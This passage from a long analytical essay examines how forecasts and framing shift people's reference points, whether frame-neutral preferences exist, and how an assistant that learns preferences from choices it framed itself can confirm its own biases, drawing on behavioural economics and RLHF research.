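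However, the same people reacted no more strongly to shortfalls than to windfalls in their ordinary working week. Adamo and Cantarella attribute the difference to attention. The experiment displayed the pay throughout, while many workers did not keep track of what they earned during the week. If this explanation is right, a forecast matters more when an assistant displays it beside the result.

A forecast can also disappoint people because it sounds like a promise. In *The clock is ticking—Or is it?*, Caruelle, Lervik-Olsen and Gustafsson (2023) asked 301 people to imagine a supermarket queue that took as long as they expected, five minutes less, or five minutes more. When people relied on their own expectations, a shorter wait raised satisfaction by 23 points on a 100-point scale and a longer one lowered it by only 12, the opposite of loss aversion. When the store displayed an estimate,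 the shorter wait added 12 points and the longer one subtracted 28. Most of this reversal came from customers who waited as long as expected, who were happier if the store had given an estimate (71 points, compared with 57). Those who waited too long were about equally dissatisfied with or without one. An accurate forecast may therefore please people in itself, which gives companies a reason to make their estimates accurate.

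### Anchoring is a different effect

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen. It affects what a person predicts, whereas a shifted reference point affects how she values the outcome. If the designer sees a forecast of $1,100 and then guesses that the client will pay $1,080, she may be anchored, or she may be making sensible use of information. Once the $1,000 arrives, she has nothing left to estimate, so if she still experiences it as a loss, her reference point has moved.

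When people set a price, it is hard to tell whether a forecast has become the point from which they count losses or has only changed what they think the item is worth. The property website Zillow publishes an automated valuation, the Zestimate, for 104 million American homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, studied what happened when Zillow changed its algorithm and the valuations suddenly moved. A Zestimate 1 percent higher raised the seller's asking price by 0.733 percent and, for a given asking price, raised the final sale price by 0.081 percent. This is good evidence that people act on a machine's forecast, but it does not show that they feel a loss when they get less, because a seller with no loss aversion would also ask for more if she believed her house was worth more.

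*Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* reports that when the Zestimate is too high, sellers ask too much, later cut the price by about 2 percent, and take three days longer to sell on average. They are also more likely to take the house off the market. A loss-averse seller might do that to avoid accepting less than the forecast, but a seller who still believed the forecast might do it too.

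*Reference Price Updating in the Housing Market* (Guo, 2023) comes closer to isolating a reference point by studying owners who had their homes appraised when they refinanced. Prices later fell, so many owners could expect to sell for less than the appraisal. An expected loss of 10 percent relative to the appraisal raised the asking price by 4.4 percent, while the same expected loss relative to the original purchase price raised it by at most 1 percent. Because the appraisals were out of date by then, sellers seem to have used them more as a reference point than as a reasonable estimate of value. Anchoring on the old figure could still explain part of the effect.

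The call-center results are easier to interpret. Loss aversion would explain why callers became so much more sensitive to each minute once the announced wait had passed. Anchoring on the announced wait offers no obvious explanation for that change.

### When an AI predicts the user's own choice

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments in which people gave up money after hearing that an AI had predicted their behavior. The experiments were based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

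In the first study, 41 percent of people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had determined what was in the box. In the second, 42 to 45 percent gave it up with an AI and 15 percent with a random process. Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. No algorithm had predicted anything, and the researchers had told participants nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy, but participants in the second study guessed that it was right about 62 percent of the time. In a further five-round study, 31 percent still gave up the dollar in the last round even though the AI had been wrong about them every time.

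These results bear on reference points only indirectly. The AI predicted participants' choices, not their earnings, and participants did not see the prediction before choosing. Nobody measured whether they felt a gain or a loss. Naito and Shirado explain the behavior by evidential reasoning, in which a person treats her own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Someone with no loss aversion could reason this way too.

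The experiments do support the idea that people can come to believe an AI's forecast, since many credited an AI with predictive power before it had shown any. This trust is not specific to AI, as predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect in a study with imagined everyday situations.

### Reasons to forecast too low or too high

In the fee calculation, every dollar taken off the forecast makes the designer happier with the same $1,000. A forecast of $800 would raise the value she places on that fee to 1,200. The formula sets no lower limit on the forecast, but in practice she has to find it credible and still take the job. If another client offers her $975, a forecast of $950 could lead her to accept that offer and earn $25 less.

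Businesses already use this strategy. Disney's parks deliberately overstate waiting times at their attractions, according to research cited by Caruelle and colleagues. The University of Cincinnati's *HBR: It pays to underpromise and overdeliver on wait times* (2020) reports research suggesting that companies can serve more customers by giving pessimistic waiting times and then beating them. *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* finds that food-delivery customers are more likely to order again when a meal arrives earlier than the app predicted, and less likely when it arrives later. Its analysis suggests that cautious estimates gain more future orders than they lose by showing customers a longer wait. Customers may order less after a late meal both because they feel the delay as a loss and because they learn that the app is unreliable.

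A seller who is paid when the customer commits has the opposite incentive, because a high forecast makes the offer attractive and the disappointment comes after the sale. Guo recounts a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused the lender Washington Mutual of pressuring an appraisal company to inflate home values.

A high forecast can also motivate someone to seek a higher fee. Suppose a freelance marketplace takes a percentage of the designer's fee, so it earns more when she does. While her fee is below the forecast, another dollar is worth 3.25 units to her: 1 for the dollar itself and 2.25 for reducing a loss. Above the forecast, another dollar is worth only 2 units. Raising the forecast from $950 to $1,100 increases the value of the step from $1,000 to $1,100 from 200 units to 325, which gives her more reason to bargain or work longer.

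Both incentives appear in delivery dates for online shopping. V, Sundaram and Tallamraju (2021), in *Online Fashion Commerce*, built a forecasting model for a fashion retailer that would lose orders if it quoted too late a date and customers if it quoted too early a one. They trained the model with different penalties for the two errors. If each day late costs the retailer three times as much as each day early, the best date to quote is one by which 75 percent of parcels will have arrived. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026) shows that a heavier penalty on late errors helps a model identify late deliveries but makes it predict the exact day less often. Quoting the cautious date is honest if the customer knows that three in four parcels arrive by then, but it misleads her if she takes it for the most likely date.

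A forecaster can respond to both incentives at different times. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examined the allegation that stock analysts start with optimistic earnings forecasts and then lower them until the company can beat them. Later research described by Washington University in St. Louis found that analysts keep their earnings forecasts low to please managers, and pass good news to clients through the text of their reports and their share-price targets. People who see only the earnings forecast get a distorted picture.

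### Ranges, stated uncertainty and timing

A calibrated range contains the outcome as often as the forecaster says it will, about 80 times in 100 for an 80 percent range. Whether it prevents felt losses depends on how people use it. The bonus contract pays $1,150 or $900 with equal chance. If the designer hears only the average, $1,025, her pay will be $125 above or below it, and by the same formula the contract is worth about $947 to her on average. If she hears both amounts and compares her pay with each, as in the Kőszegi–Rabin model, the result is again $947. The range helps only if she regards any amount inside it as what she expected. Then neither payment counts as a gain or a loss, and the contract is worth the full $1,025 to her.

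Experiments suggest that people do use ranges somewhat in this way. *How Should Time Estimates Be Structured to Increase Customer Satisfaction?* (Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst, 2025) reports eight experiments in which 5,323 participants saw an app's time estimates and a series of actual times. They rated the app higher when it gave a range than when it gave a single time. According to Chicago Booth's *Late Deliveries Annoy Customers . . . but Don't Have To*, those who had seen a moderate range were less likely to call a late delivery "unexpectedly late", and participants preferred a range of 35–55 minutes to a single cautious estimate of 55 minutes. This preference for an honest range over a padded number weakens the business case for shading. But the participants were judging an app from simulated deliveries rather than real orders of their own.

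The range also has to be narrow enough to be useful. In *How Should Time Estimates be Structured to Increase Consumer Satisfaction?*, an earlier version of the work, Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst (2021) reported that people liked a range of 15–75 minutes less than a single estimate, even though the range covered 99 percent of the outcomes. People preferred accurate estimates to cautious ones from a GPS app, but for food delivery they liked cautious estimates at least as much.

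An assistant can also give one figure and say how uncertain it is, for example that the fee will probably be about $1,000 but has a one in five chance of falling below $900. This should make the user less sure of getting $1,000, and the possibility of a lower fee may become part of her reference point. But if people have to absorb odds before the odds affect their reference points, as Heffetz suspects, the effect could be small, and the prominent $1,000 might remain her reference point.

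Timing matters because beliefs can change faster than reference points. Card and Dahl tested whether violence after a loss depended on what fans should have expected at halftime, when the score had already made many losses likely. They found no sign that it did, and pregame expectations still explained the pattern. In *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2022) studied online auctions that end abruptly when another buyer pays a fixed price. New bidders who lost this way were 6 percentage points more likely to leave the site for each additional day they had led.

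Holding back a forecast until the last moment would give a user less time to become attached to it, but it would also leave her without information she needs to plan. Forecasts are useful. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* describes a study of 4,027 Pittsburgh properties in which Zillow's valuations helped both buyers and sellers on balance. It is better to give the forecast when the user has a decision to make and to correct it as soon as the evidence changes. If the assistant learns on Monday that the client has cut the budget to $1,000, telling the designer that day gives her until payday to get used to the lower figure.

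## Is there a true preference beneath the different frames?

The designer in the fee example refuses the bonus contract when she counts from $1,000 and signs it when she counts from $1,150. To help her, an assistant needs to know which choice, if either, reflects what she wants. A frame-neutral preference is a ranking of the options that she would hold however they are described. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether people have such preferences and how to find them.

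### Preferences formed while answering

One view is that she has no ranking until someone asks for it. Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often form a preference while answering a question, rather than recalling a stored ranking. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Slovic illustrates it with an old joke in which a baseball umpire says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

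The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how a researcher asks. Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players compared a fairly safe bet, with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24, with a long shot that had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose each about equally often, but 88 percent of the time they set a higher selling price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 percent asked more for the long shot.

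A player like this can lose money without gambling. A dealer could sell her the long shot at her high price, let her swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back at her lower price. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by testing thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Later work traced most of them to the pricing question, which draws attention to the dollar payoffs because it asks for an answer in dollars. When the prizes were not money but items such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

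In *The Construction of Preference*, which they edited in 2006, Lichtenstein and Slovic present it as a general feature of judgment that people often build preferences on the spot from whatever cues they have. On this view, the assistant cannot find out how the designer ranks the fee and the contract, because she forms the ranking as she reads, and the description is one of her cues. She might choose the fixed fee and then demand more than $1,000 to give up the contract.

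The evidence is strongest for close calls. The casino bets had the same average value, so we can learn little from the experiment about choices where one option is clearly better. Reversals disappeared in some experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experience may uncover a preference people already had, or it may teach them to construct a consistent one.

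### Correcting the bias

Many behavioral economists assume that people have stable preferences hidden by psychological biases. They try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, an approach called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, identify this approach in the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of the nudge. Thaler and Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

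Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues developed a numerical version in 2001. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to those answers, removes loss aversion and probability weighting, and chooses with what is left. In the fee example, setting λ to 1 makes the bonus contract the better option from all three reference points, so the purified preference is to sign.

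Infante and colleagues object that nobody has shown that such a preference exists. The approach assumes that inside each person is a perfectly rational agent, cut off from the world by faulty psychology, but it doesn't explain how that agent forms its preferences. In the mug experiment, the median seller asked for $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

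Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control, so he knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not determine which is better for him overall, and if they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to fill the gap arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing about Joe from his invented ranking.

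Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are ordinary mistakes. For example, a household wants to pay less for the same electricity, so one that picks a more expensive tariff because the price list is confusing has made an error. The designer would make the same kind of error if she thought that "lose $100" meant paying the client $100. But if she understands the payments and the odds, greater intelligence won't settle what she should do. The purified answer came from setting λ to 1, which assumes that her loss aversion is a mistake.

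*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Its defense depends on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This avoids the doubtful psychology of an inner agent, but always signing would be as coherent as always refusing. Her other attitudes might settle which she prefers, for instance if she has long valued a steady income above a chance of extra money, but they may not.

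### Rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do without hidden preferences and use only choices. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an ancillary condition, meaning a feature such as the wording or the order of the options that may affect the choice but should not affect how an adviser evaluates it. They then define a relation P*:

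x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any admissible choice situation.

This relation may leave some pairs unranked, but it never ranks options in a circle. It also never ranks an option above one the person chose when both were available in an admissible situation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this second property ranks more pairs.

In the fee example, the designer takes the fixed fee when she counts from $1,000 and the contract when she counts from $1,150. If both descriptions are admissible, the first choice rules out ranking the contract above the fee under P*, and the second rules out the reverse, so the rule leaves the two options unranked.

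Bernheim and Rangel's rule does rank other offers. Suppose the contract's lower payment stays at $900 and the higher one varies. The designer again counts from the lower payment, the fixed fee or the higher payment, with the 1992 value function and probabilities at face value. She takes the fixed fee from all three reference points if the higher payment is below about $1,083, and the contract from all three if it is above about $1,251. The description changes her choice only between those amounts. If λ were 1, the range would shrink to roughly $1,083 to $1,120. This fits Bernheim and Rangel's general result that, as inconsistencies become smaller, their rule approaches the standard one, under which people prefer what they choose.

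The rule can rank more pairs if an adviser excludes some situations. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which a person misperceives her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the street, although traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit by a car. Similarly, an adviser could disregard the designer's choice under a description she had misread. If she understood every description, this test gives no reason to exclude any of them.

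She could also say which description she would rather decide under, but that is another choice, and its wording might influence her too. Bernheim and Rangel see no compelling reason to give such higher-level choices priority, since someone could question those choices as well.

The rule is hard to fault as a minimum standard, but it offers no guidance on the choices where an adviser's framing has the most influence, because it leaves those choices unranked.

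### Learning from people who choose consistently

To apply this rule, a researcher has to know how the same person chooses in different frames, but most data show each person in only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to learn something about preferences from such data. Their basic method covers two options and two frames and rests on four assumptions:

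- Frame separability: a person's preference between the options does not depend on the frame.
- Frame exogeneity: the frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose in either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- Frame monotonicity: the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

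Suppose researchers show the designer's offer to two large random groups of freelancers. When the description starts from $1,000, 30 percent sign the contract. When it starts from $1,150, 60 percent sign. By monotonicity, the 30 percent who sign even when the description starts from $1,000 would sign in either frame. The 40 percent who refuse even when it starts from $1,150 would refuse in either frame. That leaves 30 percent who follow the frame. Among the 70 percent who choose consistently, the share who prefer the contract is

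0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) ≈ 43 percent.

The preferences of the other 30 percent are unknown, so the share of all the freelancers who prefer the contract could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. It is 43 percent only if people who follow the frame have the same preferences, on average, as people who don't.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a company pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 49.1 percent took part, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9 percent did. So 63.2 percent would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7 percent of this consistent group preferred to take part. Among the employees who followed the default, the estimated share who preferred to take part is 70.9 percent if they resemble consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, and 56.1 percent if people follow the default when they have little at stake. Under either estimate, a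 majority of all employees preferred to take part, which neither enrollment rate could have shown alone.

Some of these assumptions are less secure when the frame is a reference point. Monotonicity could fail because loss-averse and gain-seeking people can react in opposite directions, as Campos-Mercade and colleagues found when they changed people's expectations. Goldin and Reck show that without monotonicity, most people may prefer one option even though most choose the other in both frames. Separability fails if the reference point changes how good an outcome is for a person, not only how she chooses.

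The method also assumes that people who follow the frame have a preference to estimate. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that anyone who doubts this should use only the figure for the consistent group. An estimate that 43 percent of similar freelancers prefer the contract may be useful advice for the designer, but it does not show that she has a preference.

### When it is reasonable to respond to a frame

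A listener may have good reason to respond to wording, though the approaches so far treat its influence as something to remove or work around. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice of frame leaks information. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and half full if it used to be empty. A listener can therefore learn something about what the glass held before, even though the two phrases are logically equivalent. *Framing provides reasons* (2022) similarly argues that a frame can act as implicit testimony, which a rational person should take into account.

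If an assistant compares the contract with $1,000, the designer may infer that $1,000 is the normal rate. That inference is sensible if the assistant chose the figure because it is the normal rate, but unfounded if the assistant took the first number in the client's email. Information leakage cannot explain every reversal. A designer who already knows the going rate and still changes her mind when the comparison changes is probably not responding to new information.

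David Mandel offered a different defense in 2014, arguing that many readers of the disease problem take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Saving at least 200 people is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average, and at least 400 deaths are worse than a gamble with 400 deaths on average. A reader who takes the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame would then be consistent, because the two problems have different outcomes. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (2022), he concludes that such experiments support no inference about human rationality if the descriptions are not equivalent.

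The evidence is mixed. The framing effect disappeared when Druckman stated both the lives saved and the lives lost, which fits Mandel's view. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect persisted when they removed the ambiguity. In any case, a contract that pays exactly $1,150 or $900 is hard to read as paying "at least" that amount.

In 2022, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made the bolder claim that a person can rationally respond differently to two frames even if she knows they describe the same outcome, because each brings out different real reasons. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his people, but he prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter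 are the same act. In the designer's case, counting from $1,000 brings out one real reason, the value of a secure income, and counting from $1,150 brings out another, the value of a chance at the top payment.

In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon can value obedience and hate murder without ranking the same act both above and below the alternative, though he still has to weigh the two against each other. In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) argues that Bermúdez claims too little, because moral reasons may explain reversals even in standard experiments.

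*Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (Sher and McKenzie, 2022) offers the most convincing defense, which challenges the standard of invariance itself. Invariance presupposes that a rational person has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or finds them equally good. If she can rationally lack a ranking, she can choose differently under different descriptions without contradicting herself. Lacking a ranking is different from a tie. If the designer found the fee and the contract exactly equal, adding $50 to the contract's higher payment would make her prefer the contract. But at $1,200 her choice still depends on the description.

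But incomplete preferences can cost money. She might pay $10 to swap the contract for the fixed fee after one description and $10 to swap back after another. A person with gaps in her ranking needs to remember her earlier choices, or someone who controls the descriptions can take her money.

### Whether felt losses count

If a loss really feels worse than an equal gain feels good, a person who avoids losses may be looking after her own interests. In that case, removing loss aversion from her choices removes something she cares about. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, make this question explicit with a formula for how well off a person is:

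U* = u(x) + y + π · v(x, r)

Here u(x) is the ordinary value of having an amount x of some good, y is the money left for other things, and v(x, r) is the additional gain or loss from comparing x with the reference point r. The person chooses as if π were 1. An adviser who regards loss aversion as an error sets π to 0 when judging the result, and one who thinks that felt gains and losses matter sets it to 1. The person's choices are the same in both cases, so an adviser cannot tell from them which value of π is right.

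Reck and Seibold study choices without risk, but the same distinction applies to the designer. As in the forecast example, each dollar of gain adds one extra unit and each dollar of loss subtracts an extra 2.25. With $1,000 as the reference point, the contract is worth 1,025 units on average if loss aversion is an error, and 987.5 if felt gains and losses count. The fixed fee is worth 1,000 either way, so refusing the contract is a mistake on the first view and the right decision on the second.

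The two views agree more about which reference point is better for her.

| Reference point | She takes | Value if loss aversion is an error | Value if felt gains and losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Fixed fee | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $900 | Contract | 1,025 | 1,150 |

The lower reference point is better on both views. It keeps her from turning down a better offer, which matters if loss aversion is an error, and it spares her the feeling of loss, which matters if felt losses count. Reck and Seibold prove a general version of this for choices without risk, using a simple model of loss aversion that leaves out the tendency for each further dollar of gain or loss to matter less.

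Reck and Seibold apply the result to Germany, where many workers retire exactly at the official "normal" age. In the simple model, raising that age by a year makes workers better off whether or not loss aversion is an error. The effect of paying people to retire later does depend on that judgment. They also point out that the model, taken at face value, implies that the highest possible retirement age is best. That conclusion can change if people feel losses of income as well as losses of leisure.

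Research on emotions does not settle the value of π. Card and Dahl's finding that domestic violence rises after unexpected football defeats suggests that some losses relative to expectations have serious emotional effects. But Deborah Kermer and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who gambled for small sums expected losing to upset them more than it did. A person who refuses a bet because she overestimates how bad she will feel is making a mistake, even if feelings count toward her welfare.

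How the designer feels about $900 also depends on her reference point when the money arrives, which may differ from the one she had while reading the offer. If the assistant's wording affects her only while she is deciding, she may avoid a loss she would never have felt. Loss aversion is a better guide to her interests when the reference point is one she will keep, such as an amount she has already budgeted for.

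### Which choices have a frame-neutral answer

Some preferences are frame-neutral because the choice stays the same however the options are accurately described. The designer prefers a fixed $1,000 to a fixed $950 under any accurate description. In the calculation above, if the contract's higher payment is $1,300, she also prefers the contract to the fixed fee from all three reference points. Such preferences may be common even in the disease problem, where up to half of people could have chosen the same program in both frames.

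The claim holds for choices that flip with the wording, provided that the person understands the options and the wording gives her no new information. If the designer knows the going rate, has read the contract correctly and still changes her answer when the description changes, she has no frame-neutral preference between the two offers. She can form one by deciding how much a secure $1,000 matters to her this month. An adviser can recommend an option by treating loss aversion as an error, or by pointing to what similar freelancers choose, but neither recommendation would be based on a preference she already had.

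## What does an assistant learn from choices it has framed itself?

The designer who refuses the bonus contract under one description and signs it under another doesn't consistently prefer either offer, but an assistant that remembers its users may still record a preference. If it described the contract as paying either $150 more or $100 less than the fixed fee, and she turned it down, it might store a note that she prefers secure income without recording that it had chosen the description.

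Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices or ratings. The usual method gives each outcome a number, its reward, and assumes that people mostly choose the outcome with the higher reward:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A's reward is 1.4 higher than B's, a person picks A about 80 percent of the time. The system cannot observe the rewards, so it estimates them by finding the values that make the observed choices most likely. Developers use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly. The formula has no term for the wording in which a person saw A and B.

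### Why one refusal is hard to interpret

At least three kinds of people would refuse the contract when it is described relative to $1,000. The first is loss-averse, with λ = 2.25, and adopts whatever baseline is used in the description. The second is equally loss-averse but always uses the amount she can be sure of as her reference point, as under the MaxMin rule. The third has no reference point. She cares only about her total wealth W and strongly dislikes risk, with a utility of, say, −e^(−W/250), so her existing wealth doesn't affect the choice. If we scale her utility so that the fixed fee has a value of −1, the contract has a value of −½(e^−0.6 + e^0.4), or about −1.02, so she refuses too.

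Two further choices would tell these people apart.

| Person | Original offer, counted from $1,000 | $1,015 or $990, counted from $1,000 | Original offer, counted from $1,150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, adopts the named baseline | Refuses | Refuses | Signs |
| Loss-averse, counts from the sure amount | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Risk-averse, no reference point | Refuses | Signs | Refuses |

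The middle choice cuts the stakes to a tenth. Over such small amounts, the risk-averse person's utility is almost a straight line, so she accepts a bet that is good on average. Loss aversion does not fade at small stakes, because a loss of $10 still weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of $10.

The assistant cannot tell from the smaller bet whether the designer already had the $1,000 baseline in mind or took it from the assistant. To find out, it has to describe the offer from another baseline, which means using its framing power to measure that power. If the offer is real, the new description may lead her to sign a contract she would otherwise have refused. A hypothetical question avoids this risk, but she may remember her earlier answer and repeat it.

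### A limit that more data cannot remove

Even a complete record of someone's choices in every frame would not reveal what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her policy, p(R), which is what she does in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The designer may refuse the contract because she values security and chooses well, or because she wants the highest average pay and chooses badly. The choices in the table separate three people only because the list of candidates was short.

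Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to identify her values, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. For example, she could be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does, or she could value nothing and merely act. Reversing both her values and how she acts on them also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and consistently defeats herself.

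These results assume a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. The further claim that a sensible account of human values is more complex than the absurd ones rests on informal argument. Still, it is hard to avoid the main conclusion that the system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake. Treating all loss aversion as an error is one such assumption.

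This limit affects advice more than prediction. A system could learn exactly how the designer responds to each description, and so be able to steer her choices, without learning which response serves her best.

### How framing and learning form a loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The assistant describes an offer from some baseline.
2. The user chooses, partly because of that baseline.
3. The system records the choice as a preference.
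4. The assistant uses the record to decide how to describe the next offer.

Suppose the designer receives five similar offers. The assistant's first description uses $1,000 as the reference point, and she refuses. The assistant starts each later description with the secure amount because it has inferred that she likes security, and she refuses those offers too. If a system assumes that people choose what they prefer 80 percent of the time, each refusal multiplies its odds that she prefers fixed fees by four, so five refusals take it from even odds to 1,024 to 1. Had the first description used $1,150 as the reference point, and the later ones had done the same, she would have signed all five offers and the system would have reached the same odds for the opposite view.

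A system that also considered whether she was following the wording would be more careful. A cautious person would likely refuse, and so would someone who adopts the baseline she is given, so the refusals do not help the system distinguish between the two.

The loop confirms itself when the record determines the frame and the frame determines the choice. It can correct itself if either link breaks. A good enough offer breaks the second link. If the contract's higher payment is $1,300, the designer signs even when the description counts from $1,000, and her choice contradicts the record. But an assistant that has stopped showing her contracts with variable pay will never see her sign one. Varying the baseline at random breaks the first link and provides the kind of data required for Goldin and Reck's method. Storing the description with each choice is an easy precaution that lets the system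 give the choice less weight later. The user can also correct a mistaken note if the assistant shows it to her.

Trying to correct a user's bias can create the same problem. An assistant that thinks the designer's refusal was a mistake might switch to counting from $1,150 and, when she signs, conclude that it has uncovered her real preference.

If an assistant's framing leads a user to choose an option, the assistant can wrongly record that the user prefers it, and having made the choice can then lead the user to prefer it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Framing is also most likely to decide the choice in those cases.

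Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested parts of this loop in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They asked people to compare two routes for a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The participants had already learned how many points each move, coin and destination was worth, so the researchers knew the true rewards. In one experiment with 124 people, some saw each route's total points, some saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their choices shifted toward whichever number they saw, and the rewards an algorithm learned from those choices changed too.

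Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a useful tool, since developers can design the interface so that people answer the way the algorithm assumes. It also means that people with the same values can produce different training data. Showing people a number goes further than framing because it adds information. When the researchers changed only the question, the effects were less consistent.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings from language-model research. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistency has many causes besides wording, so this figure does not measure the effect of framing. They propose asking raters the same question in equivalent wordings and treating stable answers as better evidence of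 a genuine preference. They accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference. But a model should not learn variation that only reflects the wording.

### Models with a built-in reference point

If people judge outcomes relative to a reference point, a system could include one in its model of them. Two well-known attempts to do this, one in robotics and one in language-model training, show how much it matters who sets the reference point.

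Robots that work with people have to predict what those people will do. A common model assumes that people are most likely to take the action with the highest average reward, so it can't explain why most people would choose something else. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replaced it with prospect theory in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. They asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people chose to stop. Prospect theory predicted these choices more accurately than the common model. When the chance was 95 percent, stopping was also better on average, and the two models did equally well.

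In a second task, people and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it averaged 21. Ten people did the task in the laboratory and built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. A robot that predicted this choice got in their way less, and they finished sooner.

These studies support a better model of risk but provide little evidence about reference points. Mild risk aversion is enough to make someone take a sure 20 points over a gamble worth 21 on average. The studies also fixed the boundary between gains and losses at a reward of zero, so the robot could not learn that a person used a different reference point.

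Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, applies prospect theory to training language models. It needs only a label saying whether each answer is good or bad, and no comparisons between answers. For an answer y to a prompt x, it calculates

r = log(probability of y in the model being trained / probability of y in its starting version)

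The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers the model would currently give. If training has doubled the probability of a good answer, r is about 0.69, and if z₀ is 0.20, the answer counts as a gain of 0.49. The value of a good answer is λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)), and that of a bad one is λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)). σ is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point, β controls how quickly it flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set the weights of good and bad answers. Training therefore has the most effect on answers whose r is near z₀ and almost none on those whose r is far from it.

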